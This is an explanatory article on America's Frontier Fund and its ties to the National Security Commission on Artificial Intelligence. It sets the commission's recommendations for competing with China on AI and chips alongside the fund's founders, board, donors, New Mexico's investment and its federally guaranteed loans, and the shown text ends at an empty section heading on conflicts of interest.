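# America's Frontier Fund and the National Security Commission on AI's agenda for competing with China

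## The commission, Gilman Louie and the founding of the fund

America's Frontier Fund is a US nonprofit, founded in 2021, that runs a venture capital fund for semiconductors, artificial intelligence and other technologies it considers vital to national security. Gilman Louie, its co-founder and first chief executive, had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress created to advise on AI and defence. In March 2021, six months before the fund existed, the commission told Congress that the United States was not organised or investing to win a technology competition with China. The commission could only make recommendations. If the fund carries them out, people who advised the government on where money should go went on to raise and invest money for the same ends, with the commission's former chair among their donors. Otherwise, the fund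 is an investment firm with a well-connected founder, and the commission's report explains little about it.

### A commission that could advise but not spend

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the fiscal year 2019 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets US military policy. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission's task was to recommend to the President and Congress how to advance AI and related technologies for national security and defence. The law also listed subjects to examine, including national competitiveness, foreign cooperation, the workforce, ethics, the risks of military use and ways to encourage investment in research. Designing an investment fund was not on the list, but competitiveness was a broad enough subject for the commission to propose one.

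Congress chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, two through each of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees of the House and the Senate. Wherever NSCAI names the nominators, the committee's chair picked one member and the senior member of the other party picked the other. The executive branch chose the remaining three. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who became the commission's chair. Jack Reed, a Democrat, nominated Robert Work, the vice chair. Wilbur Ross, then secretary of commerce under President Trump, nominated Louie, who would later run the fund; Schmidt did not choose him.

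The commission was legally a federal advisory committee, an outside panel that advises the US government. It held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It had no money to invest and could not order an agency to do anything, but it could draft laws and executive orders for others to adopt. Its final report included these drafts in "blueprints for action", alongside 16 chapters of recommendations. The commission had some success with this approach. It sent recommendations to Congress from 2019 onwards, and Congress had put a number of them into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out.

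### Louie and the In-Q-Tel model

Louie was a video game executive before he became an investor. From 1999 to 2006 he was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, which the National Security Institute's profile *Gilman Louie* describes as a strategic venture fund that connects the CIA and the other US intelligence agencies with start-ups.

In an ordinary venture fund, a firm of professional investors raises a fixed pool of money from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families, who do not choose the investments. The firm buys shares in young companies. Many fail, and the fund depends on a few that grow very large and then find a buyer or list on a stock exchange. After about ten years, the limited partners get back their money and any profit, minus a yearly fee and the firm's share of the gains. This arrangement suits companies that can grow fast without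 much equipment. Jordan Blashek, who founded America's Frontier Fund with Louie, told CyberScoop in *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity* that investors had mostly kept to software and avoided deep tech, meaning companies built on new science or hardware, because of the technical risk and the long wait for sales.

In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit funded by the CIA and other intelligence agencies. It invests in companies whose products those agencies might use, so a useful product counts as a success even if the shares do only moderately well. Its investments are small by venture capital standards, typically $500,000 to $3 million according to *Working the Refs*, a critical report published in May 2022 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project. One early investment, in 2003, was in Keyhole, a satellite mapping company that Google bought a year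 later. Keyhole's software became part of Google Earth.

After In-Q-Tel, Louie co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, a conventional firm that invests in early-stage technology companies. Alsop Louie Partners' *Gilman Louie* lists him as an expert to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020, and as a member of the commission from 2018 to 2021. Schmidt chaired the board during Louie's time there, so the two men had worked together before the commission began. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that they may have known each other since the Keyhole sale, but this is a guess, because the sale is poor evidence that they had met.

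Louie's experience is a simpler explanation for the fund's origin than the commission is. He had already run a nonprofit that invested for the government and a private firm that invested for profit, and the fund combines the two.

### From the final report to the launch

*A National Frontier Tech Public Private Partnership to Spur Economic Growth* (2020) had already proposed such a body, as a partnership between government and business, in October 2020, five months before the commission's final report. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that Louie chairs, published it. According to the paper, the federal government gave universities more than $20 billion for applied research, yet only around 100 "frontier tech" companies came out of universities in 2019. It argues that the government could not pay for the growth of such companies alone and the market would not, so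 they needed a mix of public and private capital. The fund's founders made much the same case a year later. The final report may have given the idea weight in Washington, but it can't have been its only source.

The commission published its final report in March 2021. America's Frontier Fund was incorporated in Delaware on 1 September, according to its *Application for Recognition of Exemption*, the form it used to ask the US tax authority for charitable status. The commission closed in October. Amanda Miller, in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (2021), reported that the team behind its 756-page report would carry on with Schmidt's own money. The team moved to a new think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, was still chair of the think tank when he later testified at a hearing of the U.S. Congress. The think tank,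 rather than the fund, was therefore the commission's open successor.

Louie signed the tax application on 22 November 2021. It described an organisation designed much like In-Q-Tel. A government agency would give the fund a budget and a technology to pursue, and the fund would find and finance the companies. The founders expected US agency contracts to supply most of the money. To show the need for the fund, they quoted a June 2021 White House report on supply chains, but they did not mention the commission.

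When the founders had to explain in the application, at length and under penalty of perjury, what the fund was for, they did not present it as a product of the commission. That omission has limited significance. One of the grounds on which they chose to qualify was "lessening the burdens of government", so they had to show that the government regarded the fund's work as its own responsibility. A report from the sitting administration served that purpose better than one from an advisory panel that had just shut down.

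The fund came into public view in May 2022. Early that month President Biden named Louie to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the President on how well the intelligence agencies are performing. On 24 May, America's Frontier Fund (2022) announced that it would lead the Quad Investors Network, a private group of investors from the United States, Japan, Australia and India. The release mentioned the commission only in Louie's biography.

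The formal launch followed on a Thursday in June or on the first Thursday in July, though the coverage does not settle the exact day. GovConWire's *America’s Frontier Fund to Invest in AI, Microelectronics* places the announcement on a Thursday and dates the Quad news to May. CyberScoop called the fund "newly launched" in a story that EUCI (2022), a training company, reposted with the date 11 July.

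CyberScoop described the new fund as backed by the White House. The White House did not answer the reporter's questions about its role. The Quad announcement is the clearest sign of White House support from that period.

### Founders, board and donors

Louie had two co-founders. Blashek, a former Marine officer, became president and chief operating officer. He came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic and investment organisation of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. He oversaw investment programmes in national security and economic competitiveness there, according to America's Frontier Fund's *Jordan Blashek*. Edlyn Levine, the chief science officer, had no comparable tie to Schmidt or the commission. She had been chief technologist of an office at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

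The overlap of people is the best-documented part of the link. It comes from both the commission's membership and Schmidt's own organisation.

| Person | Tie to the commission or to Schmidt | Role at the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Gilman Louie | Commissioner | Co-founder and first chief executive |
| Robert Work | Vice chair of the commission | Director in November 2021, gone from the board by the launch |
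| Mignon Clyburn | Commissioner | Director at the launch |
| Eric Schmidt | Chair of the commission | Donor |
| Jordan Blashek | Former vice president of Schmidt Futures | Co-founder and president |
| Eric Braverman | Chief executive of Schmidt Futures | Director at the launch |

Work's role is easy to miss because press coverage of the launch relied on the later board. In the tax application, America's Frontier Fund listed six directors, and two of them, Louie and Work, had served on the AI commission. By the launch the board had grown to 15, and Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, was the only one of the 15 who had been on the AI commission. Most of the newcomers were investors or business figures, such as Samuel Palmisano, the former chief executive of IBM, and Nick Beim of the venture firm Venrock. The board's national security figures had served in administrations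 of both parties. Ash Carter and Michèle Flournoy had held senior Pentagon posts under President Obama, and H.R. McMaster had been President Trump's national security adviser.

Schmidt seems to have been a funder of the organization but not a director. In May 2022 the Tech Transparency Project saw a draft press release on the fund's website that listed him under "Board of Directors and anchor funders". The fund soon took the draft down. He was not on the website's list of directors or the list at the launch. According to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups and their funders, he covered more than a quarter of the fund's operating costs.

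The other donors at the launch included Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and Craig Newmark, who founded the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Fortune (2024) also lists the investor Mark Cuban. The fund's leaders told CyberScoop that the donors had given to the nonprofit and not to the investment fund inside it. If so, the donations did not entitle them to a share of any profits, but that does not settle the concerns critics later raised about conflicts of interest.

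CyberScoop wrote that the fund "appears to have grown out of" the commission's work, and the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, wrote that the work "appears to have set the stage" for it. The watchdog based its case on the people involved, the timing, and the fund's similarity to an investment consortium that the commission had proposed. CyberScoop also cited James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who said that the commission's final report was influential inside the government and had stirred White House interest in bodies like the fund. Lewis was explaining why officials welcomed the fund, not why Louie and Blashek started it. Neither outlet produced a document or a founder's statement that gave the report as the reason for starting the fund.

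### Who leads the fund in 2026

Louie still runs the fund, now with Brian Wilcove, a technology investor and general partner at the Silicon Valley firm Artiman Ventures. A copy of the fund's 2026 website, *Build the Future with Us*, lists the two as managing partners. FINTRX's *America's Frontier Management, LLC*, an entry in a database of investment advisers, lists Louie as a partner and Wilcove as managing director of the fund's management company. Louie's venture firm still calls him the fund's chief executive, so his job may have changed less than his title. Sabrina Roshan is executive director of the fund's nonprofit arm, the AFF Foundation, according to the Center for Global Development.

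The other two founders no longer appear on the team page. MITRE's profile *Jordan Blashek* described Blashek as managing partner of the fund and president of its foundation. He has since become a general partner at Overmatch Ventures, which invests in defence, space and deep tech, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jordan Blashek*. The fund no longer has the co-founder who came from Schmidt Futures, and Louie is the only person on the 2026 team page who also sat on the commission.

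## The commission's case for competing with China

The commission that Louie sat on argued that AI would decide which countries held economic and military power, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It also argued that private markets alone would not supply the technology that national security needed, so the government had to lead a technology strategy and pay for a good part of it. The commission used these claims to justify a long list of spending requests. Companies have built the leading AI models largely with private money, which weakens the case for a huge federal AI research budget. The case for public money in chips and other hardware is stronger.

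### AI as a source of national power

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, which opens the economic half of NSCAI's final report, calls AI "a new pillar of strategic competition" and predicts that the country with the most productive and resilient economy will be best placed to lead the world. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, made the military argument to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. He said that software that sifts sensor data and speeds up decisions lets a force act faster than its opponent, and that US forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years if they were slow to adopt it.

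Work also told members that the winner of the AI competition would gain $13 trillion to $15 trillion, according to the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That was an overstatement, because McKinsey's 2018 estimate of $13 trillion was for extra output across the whole world by 2030.

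The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a deeper objection in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology widely through their economies, not always those that invented it. If AI follows the same pattern, having the best model matters less than getting many firms and military units to use a good one. Louie's own testimony gives this some support, since he said that China could not compete with the top 1% of American AI talent and planned to apply American discoveries instead.

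The commission answered that the United States had to do both. It wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the computing systems, data and trained people needed for widespread use. But in giving this answer, the commission conceded much of Ding's point. If wide use matters most, a dollar spent on training officers or buying software may add more to national power than a dollar spent on AI research.

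### China's chances of taking the lead

The commissioners judged that the United States was ahead in 2021, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. Their final report called China "an AI peer in many areas" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). Asked at the hearing whether China was leading, Schmidt said the United States was "a little bit ahead but not very much". He thought American researchers had better algorithms, while China did better in electronic commerce, financial transactions and surveillance.

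Rick Larsen, a Democratic congressman, was sceptical of China's official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He said that nobody knew how China would get there and that its government would probably declare success whatever happened. But the commission also cited Chinese advances in language processing and facial recognition, a large body of respected research papers, and Chinese companies' 5G networks around the world. Work also referred members to a classified annex and said that parts of the intelligence record had surprised him, though outsiders can't assess that evidence.

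Later evidence supports the warning about a closing gap. On a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The commission's forecast runs to 2031, so it could still come true. If Ding is right, however, a lead of a few months in model quality matters little.

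### What private markets leave out

The commission's own figures raise the question of why the government should pay for AI research when technology companies already spend so much on it. *Accelerating AI Innovation*, NSCAI's detailed plan for chapter 11, cited an estimate that five American companies had spent $80.5 billion on AI research and development in 2018. Federal spending on AI research outside defence was about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020.

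The commissioners replied that companies were paying for the wrong mix of work. Firms were hiring professors and graduate students away from universities, and only the largest companies and richest universities could afford the computing power for advanced research. This was shifting research towards narrow commercial uses. The commission listed subjects that might not attract enough private money, including how to test AI systems, how to make them withstand attack and how to protect personal data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science, paid for $188 million of core AI research in 2019 but could not fund another $178 million of highly rated academic proposals. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* highlighted the commissioners' warning that consolidation in the AI industry also threatened American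 competitiveness.

The reply holds for testing methods, shared data and university computing, which benefit many people who never pay for them. But companies went on to build frontier AI models without the federal research budget the commission wanted, so the reply doesn't hold for those models.

Hardware is different because a chip or materials company often needs an expensive pilot plant before it can sell anything. The Federation of American Scientists, which Louie chairs, calls the result a "valley of death", where the company needs more money than a venture fund will provide and the project is too risky for the lenders who normally finance factories. Congress had authorised the Pentagon to invest $75 million in young hardware companies, according to a commentary in Fortune (2023), but the Pentagon was reluctant to act like a venture investor.

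Some of these companies turned to foreign money. Kacy Gerst of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told The Washington Times (2021) that some researchers the agency worked with had received their only offer of investment from abroad. American investors had turned them down, she said, because they saw no strong management team or convincing business plan. The best counterargument is that some of those refusals may have been good judgement. A public investor would need a way to tell these cases from real gaps in the market.

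### Government leadership without a "state-directed economy"

To beat China, the commissioners wanted the government to set priorities among technologies and pay for research, while companies and universities competed for the money and did the work. This looks rather like China's own method, an objection the commissioners anticipated. They denied that they wanted a "state-directed economy", a five-year plan or a copy of China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of joining civilian industry to the needs of the armed forces.

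The commission did not ask for power to order companies about, but the government would still have had to make large choices. The commission named eight priority technologies, from AI and semiconductors to biotechnology and energy. Its request for chip factories worked out at about $3 billion per project, so officials would have been choosing which few very large companies to fund.

The commission proposed "targeted disentanglement," in which the United States would cut ties with China in sectors critical to security but keep most research and commerce going. This answers a possible objection that treating AI as a race would damage science and trade that benefit both countries. The commission also proposed a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue, where the two governments would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and American officials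 would raise concerns about particular uses of technology. At the hearing, Louie defended open research as an advantage that a closed society could not match. Schmidt wanted Chinese graduate students to keep coming to the United States and to stay.

The commission left the President to decide how far targeted disentanglement would go. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) observed that no framework of principles existed for protecting technologies with both civilian and military uses, and asked the President to set one out in an executive order. The main difficulty is applying such principles, because almost all AI research has both kinds of use.

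### A council, a foundation and $32 billion for research

The commission wanted someone in the White House to be in charge of technology policy. Separate councils dealt with security, science and the economy, and only the President or Vice President could settle disputes between them. The proposed Technology Competitiveness Council would bring the same officials together under the Vice President, with a new presidential assistant running it from day to day. Its main job would be to write a national technology strategy. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists the council at $2 million a year, which is tiny compared with the other requests.

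The National Technology Foundation was a far more expensive proposal. NSF mostly supports basic science, and the new agency would take promising results through prototyping and testing to commercial use. It would accept more risk than NSF and, unlike DARPA, would also fund work outside defence. The commission suggested a budget of $1 billion for its first year, fiscal 2022, rising to $20 billion in fiscal 2026, more than twice NSF's entire 2021 budget of $8.5 billion.

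The commission proposed $2 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in fiscal 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. Some of this money would go through the new foundation, so this request overlaps with the one for the foundation. The commission separately requested $8 billion a year for defence AI research.

### The chip lead and the tax credit

Schmidt told the House subcommittees that the goal in semiconductors was to stay two generations ahead of China. Each generation of manufacturing technology fits more transistors on a chip than the last, and a new one arrives every two or three years. But he pointed out that the United States relied on factories in East Asia, particularly Taiwan, for its most advanced chips.

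The commission's plan therefore had to both bring chip production home and slow China down. It recommended export controls on a few machines that China could not easily replace, especially the advanced lithography equipment that prints patterns on chips. It asked for $12 billion for research over five years: $5 billion for a DARPA electronics programme, $4.5 billion for the Department of Energy and $2.5 billion for NSF. It also asked for $5 billion for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, and $2 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center.

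The commission wanted at least $15 billion in grants and a 40% refundable tax credit for chip factories, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. A tax credit directly reduces a company's tax bill, and if the credit is refundable, the government pays the company whatever is left once the bill reaches zero. This matters because a new chip factory can lose money for years.

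Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a factory and all of that spending qualifies for the credit. At 40%, the credit is worth $4 billion. If the company owes only $1 billion in tax, it pays no tax and receives $3 billion in cash. Congress set the rate at 25% in the CHIPS Act of 2022, which makes the credit worth $2.5 billion. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, raised the rate to 35% for facilities that come into service after 2025, or $3.5 billion in this example. It kept the 2022 requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026.

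The credit rewards a company for building in the United States, whether or not its chips are two generations ahead of China's. Keeping that lead depends more on the research money and the export controls.

### Public money for private companies

Several proposals in chapter 11 would have used public money to draw in private investment:

- The Pentagon would quadruple its contracts with young technology companies over five years and follow its many small contracts with larger ones for products that worked.
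- Agencies could require small companies to find matching private money at an earlier stage of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays such companies to develop new technology.
- The government would support up to ten regional technology clusters. Companies, local governments and federal agencies would at least match the federal grant, with a target of $50 million a year for each cluster, and some of the money could go into start-ups.
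- Technology companies would donate $1 billion over five years, through an independent nonprofit, for AI education and for data and computing power that researchers could share.

The investment consortium comes from chapter 15, on working with allies. NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order* proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries and listed "emerging technology investment" among the policies they should coordinate. The Tech Transparency Project quotes a more specific proposal from the final report, a "joint emerging-tech investment consortium" modelled on In-Q-Tel. The United States and foreign partners, whom the quoted passage does not name, would use it to encourage investment in early-stage companies whose AI technology "advances and/or protects democratic values".

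The quoted wording leaves it unclear who would pay. The consortium would "spur investment by the United States and foreign partners", which could mean that governments would invest or that they would encourage private investors to. The commission's table of funding requests to Congress has no line for the consortium, although it includes items as small as $1 million. The closest entry is $5.5 million for the State Department to support the wider coalition and related work, including contact with the private sector. That would cover staff and meetings but not a venture fund.

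### Louie on foreign investment

Hank Johnson, a Democratic congressman, asked Louie at the March 2021 hearing how widely Chinese investors were buying into American AI start-ups. Louie replied that Chinese companies, regional bodies and universities were active throughout the country. He said some of their investments were harmless, some were meant only to make money, and some were suspect.

Louie's main complaint was that the government often didn't know about these investments. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, relied on what he called a fundamentally voluntary system, although some deals in critical technologies already required a filing. Louie wanted start-ups working in AI, microelectronics, quantum computing or biotechnology to disclose any direct or indirect investment from countries such as China and Russia.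 He expected most of the deals to be fine. He also criticised the government for taking years over its list of critical technologies, which left companies guessing about what they had to report, and he suggested reviewing the paperwork for venture capital.

Louie also called the relationship with China asymmetric, because Americans who wanted to invest in Chinese companies faced heavy regulation while Chinese investors in the United States faced almost none. In his oral testimony, he did not propose an American fund to replace the Chinese money, but stricter disclosure would make such a fund more useful, because a hardware company that loses its only foreign offer still needs capital.

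### What became law or policy

The commission's early recommendations led to 13 provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2021, most of them on the AI workforce, according to James Langevin, who chaired the March hearing. The later proposals have a mixed record.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | Neither President Biden nor Congress set it up |
| National Technology Foundation | Congress wrote a technology directorate at the existing NSF into law in 2022 |
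| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research | A bipartisan group of senators was still calling for it in May 2024 |
| Shared national computing resource for AI research | NSF began a pilot in January 2024 |
| Up to ten regional technology clusters | The Commerce Department named 31 "tech hubs" in October 2023 |
| $15 billion in grants for chip factories | Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS Act |
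| 40% tax credit for chip factories | Congress enacted 25% in 2022 and 35% in 2025 |
| Science and technology dialogue with China | The two governments held a first meeting on AI in May 2024 |

The commission's proposals on chips fared best. According to the Council on Competitiveness' *Revolution in the Technology Landscape*, the office running the CHIPS Act programme announced $32.54 billion in grants to 32 companies for 48 projects in 23 states. That is more than twice what the commission had requested. But the commission was not solely responsible, because it was supporting a campaign that was already under way. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner had put a 40% refundable tax credit into a bill in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report.

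The National Semiconductor Technology Center was also created. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* describes how Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the centre, was setting up an investment fund, similar to a venture capital fund, with authority from Congress. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back the $7.4 billion set aside for Natcast.

In December 2025, the Trump administration launched Pax Silica to secure its partners' access to AI and chipmaking infrastructure, and it has since announced an allied investment consortium as part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* reports that the US government will contribute $250 million and administer the money. The founding members include the Japanese investor SoftBank and the state investment companies Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu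 Dhabi. Like the commission's proposal, the consortium brings the United States and foreign partners together to invest in technology, but this similarity doesn't show that the administration took the idea from the commission. Their purposes also differ, since the commission wanted to back early-stage companies and Pax Silica is about infrastructure.

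## How the fund combines public, charitable and private money

The commission never settled who would pay for its investment consortium. America's Frontier Fund started with donations, then added money from the state of New Mexico, and later gained the right to borrow with a federal guarantee.

A public-private fund pools private investors' money with government money, or with money borrowed on a government guarantee, and the fund's own managers choose the companies. By its own account, America's Frontier Fund had no government money when it launched in mid-2022, so it was not yet a public-private fund. Frontier Fund I has been one since November 2022, when New Mexico agreed to invest.

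### Donors and investors

The founders told CyberScoop that they put a for-profit investment fund inside a nonprofit to keep the business to its mission. Donors to the nonprofit, now called the AFF Foundation, can't expect their money back if the nonprofit closes. America's Frontier Fund's *Form 1023*, its November 2021 application for tax exemption, cites a clause in the charter that sends any remaining assets to another charitable purpose or to a government.

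The charitable side is small. Kindora's *AFF FOUNDATION*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists revenue of $4.1 million and expenses of $4.6 million for 2024. An earlier tax return, in ProPublica's *America Frontier Fund*, shows gross receipts of $9.4 million.

Kindora also traces $14.1 million in grants from 17 funders, though it warns that some matches may be approximate. Half of that, $7.1 million, came from the New Venture Fund, a nonprofit that manages projects for other donors. Another $4 million came from Donor Advised Charitable Giving, where donors recommend grants but the sponsoring charity legally makes them. The filings don't identify the original donors of the money from these two intermediaries, which is nearly four-fifths of the traced total.

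Investors in Frontier Fund I are limited partners, and the company that manages the fund, called the general partner, takes a share of the gains. In its November 2022 announcement, America's Frontier Fund promised to pursue "outsized returns for Limited Partners", and the founders did not ask investors to accept lower returns for the sake of the national interest.

If the nonprofit owns the general partner, the managers' share of the gains goes to a charity, whereas managers who own it themselves can profit personally, as they would at any venture firm. A federal notice of April 2026 identifies the general partner as Frontier Fund I Alpha GP, LLC, and lists venture partner John Watters as a 3% owner. It does not name the owners of the other 97%.

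### What the founders sought from government

In May 2022 the founders were preparing to present the fund as the nation's first "public-private" fund of its kind. Their draft press release, which the Tech Transparency Project saw, said the fund could "invest government funding designated for technology development" as well as private capital. A job advertisement listed the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy as the main government clients.

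According to Fox Business' *Nonprofit investment fund aims to bring tech edge, jobs back to US*, the fund stressed at its launch that it had received no government funding, though it still hoped to bring governments in. This is consistent with the draft, which described what the structure allowed.

InfluenceWatch, citing a New York Times article by Ephrat Livni of 9 June 2022, reports that the group had met members of Congress to ask for about $1 billion. This account is second-hand, and InfluenceWatch wrongly names Schmidt and Thiel as the fund's founders. But the request fits the tax application, in which the founders expected federal agencies to supply most of the money. The fund is known to have secured far less public money since then, and none of it was a grant from Congress.

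### New Mexico's $100 million

The fund's first known public investor was New Mexico. In November 2022 the New Mexico State Investment Council, which manages the state's permanent funds, voted unanimously to commit $100 million. AP (2022) reported that this was the council's biggest commitment to a single venture fund and that the money would come from the Severance Tax Permanent Fund, which the state funds with taxes on oil, gas and other natural resources.

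New Mexico made its commitment to Frontier Fund I, although AP described the recipient as a nonprofit. This made the state a limited partner with a claim on the returns, while Schmidt and Thiel had given donations. The fund announced the commitment as "up to" $100 million. Limited partners pay in their commitments as the managers call for money, rather than all at the start.

Only half of the $100 million is now for Frontier Fund I. According to the New Mexico State Investment Council's *Investing in New Mexico through the Strategic Venture Capital Program* (2025), the fund first put $10 million of the commitment into Roadrunner, its start-up studio in Albuquerque. In August 2024 the council split the commitment into $50 million for Roadrunner's own fund and $50 million for a vehicle called Frontier Fund I Alpha. Two months later that vehicle received a federal licence to borrow. The timing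 suggests that the managers may have created it with the licence in mind.

New Mexico invested for its own reasons. The New Mexico State Investment Council (2025) explained in a press release that state law requires the programme to seek both a positive financial return and new industries in the state. The council can count the investment as a success if it makes money and creates local jobs, whatever happens in the competition with China.

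### Federally guaranteed loans

The federal licence came from the Small Business Administration (SBA), an agency that helps small companies get finance. Under its investment company programme, the SBA provides government-guaranteed loans to private funds, which invest the borrowed money in companies alongside their limited partners' money.

In December 2022 the SBA and the Pentagon announced a version of the programme for technologies that the Pentagon considers critical. The SBA contributes its experience of licensing funds, and the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital contributes technical knowledge, according to the SBA's policy statement (SBA, 2023). The first 13 funds planned to invest more than $2.8 billion in over 1,000 companies. America's Frontier Fund was among 17 further funds that the Pentagon listed shortly before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to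 *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund* (Mathews, 2026).

Frontier Fund I reportedly combines $140 million of private capital with $175 million of government loans. Official sources support the loan figure only as a maximum. Each fund in the programme can borrow up to $175 million, according to the government press release reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *DoD and SBA Announce First Licensed Funds For SBIC Critical Technology Initiative* (2024). SBA's *Small Business Investment Company License Issuance* (2024) dates Frontier Fund I Alpha's licence to 7 October 2024 and limits its borrowing to 1.25 times its eligible capital. The reported figures fit that limit, since 1.25 times $140 million is $175 million, but they don't show how much investors have paid in or how much the fund has borrowed.

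Mare Liberum, another fund in the programme, invests in maritime technology. It can borrow up to $150 million if it raises $120 million from private limited partners, again a ratio of 1.25. Interest builds up, but the fund repays nothing for ten years, which suits deep tech. Mare Liberum's Erik Bethel told Mathews that the vetting took about ten months and cost a six-figure sum in legal fees.

Suppose Frontier Fund I borrowed the full $175 million at 5% interest, a rate chosen only for illustration, and invested it with $140 million from limited partners. After ten years it would owe about $285 million. Suppose too that it then sold everything and repaid the loan first. Leaving aside fees, there are three possible outcomes:

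- If the investments had doubled from $315 million to $630 million, $345 million would remain for the investors and managers. That is about 2.5 times what the investors put in, compared with twice their money if the fund had not borrowed.
- If the investments had only kept their value, $30 million would remain of the investors' $140 million.
- If the investments had fallen to $200 million, the investors would lose everything and the government guarantee would have to cover $85 million.

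The loan increases the limited partners' gains and losses. Their money absorbs the first losses, so the government is better protected, but it gets no share of a big success.

It also means that "private fund" is a loose description. If Frontier Fund I borrowed the maximum, government-backed loans would supply 56% of its $315 million. If the $140 million of "private" capital includes New Mexico's $50 million, which is unclear, public or publicly guaranteed money could make up to 71% of the total.

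### Other ways to invest public money

Unlike In-Q-Tel, Frontier Fund I has to satisfy investors who want a financial return, so a technology that helped the government but made little money would be a poor result for them.

The Semiconductor Industry Investment Fund, which Switzer (2023) proposed to Congress in *The Si² Fund*, more closely resembles the loan programme. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's successor, published the paper, but Switzer was a fellow on leave from the State Department and wrote in his own name. He started from the view that the CHIPS Act was too small. Its $39 billion for factories came to $7.8 billion a year, just over 4% of what the chip industry was expected to invest worldwide in 2022.

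Switzer proposed a fund of funds, which would invest in other investment funds rather than directly in companies. The government would put in $10 billion, and its money could make up at most 30% of each partner fund. At that limit, the partner funds would total about $33 billion. If they then took just under half of each project, as the investor Brookfield had done with an Intel factory, Switzer estimated that total investment could reach $60 billion.

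Private managers would make the final decisions, which Switzer hoped would answer the complaint that officials were "picking winners". Private investors would be paid first. The government would earn nothing until their return had passed the ten-year average of the S&P 500 share index, and would then get only the average yield on five-year Treasury bonds. The investors would keep the rest. America's Frontier Fund could have applied to such a scheme as a partner fund, but it is not a fund of funds.

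The SBA programme already does something similar. Its federal backing can reach 1.25 times a fund's private capital, or 56% of the total, compared with 30% under Switzer's proposal. But the SBA's money is a loan that the fund must repay with interest, whereas under Switzer's proposal the government would be paid after the private investors.

The Commerce Department, by contrast, now takes shares in companies itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a Justice Department opinion when he withdrew the money for Natcast, the chip research nonprofit. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the opinion found the Biden administration had broken the law by creating a corporation to act as a government agency without specific permission from Congress. The Justice Department had earlier suggested informally that the plan was lawful.

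America's Frontier Fund does not seem vulnerable to that argument, because private founders created it and it doesn't run a government programme. But Natcast's end shows the risk of depending on one department. A source told Zhang that the Commerce Department's new leadership had held up Natcast's planned investment fund by withholding approvals.

The White House took a stake in Intel in August 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department gave its chip research office an investment fund that can invest in companies as a whole, whereas earlier awards paid for particular research projects. NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2026) allows the department to require shares, royalties or rights to inventions in return. Two months later the Department of Commerce (2026) announced a $500 million award to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new materials, in exchange for a non-controlling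 minority stake. The award is nearly three times the maximum Frontier Fund I can borrow under the programme.

| Model | Source of public money | Who chooses the companies | Who gains if they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Q-Tel | Intelligence agencies | In-Q-Tel | The nonprofit, and agencies that use the products |
| Frontier Fund I | New Mexico and federally guaranteed loans | The fund's managers | Limited partners, including New Mexico, and the general partner |
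| Switzer's fund of funds | $10 billion from the federal government | Managers of private partner funds | Mainly private investors |
| Commerce Department | CHIPS Act research money | Federal officials | The government and the other shareholders |

When the government buys shares in companies directly, taxpayers have the strongest claim to the gains if those companies succeed, but officials have to pick them. Frontier Fund I leaves that choice to investors with their own money at risk, and the public has to trust that those investors have no other interest in the companies they pick.

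### Possible conflicts of interest

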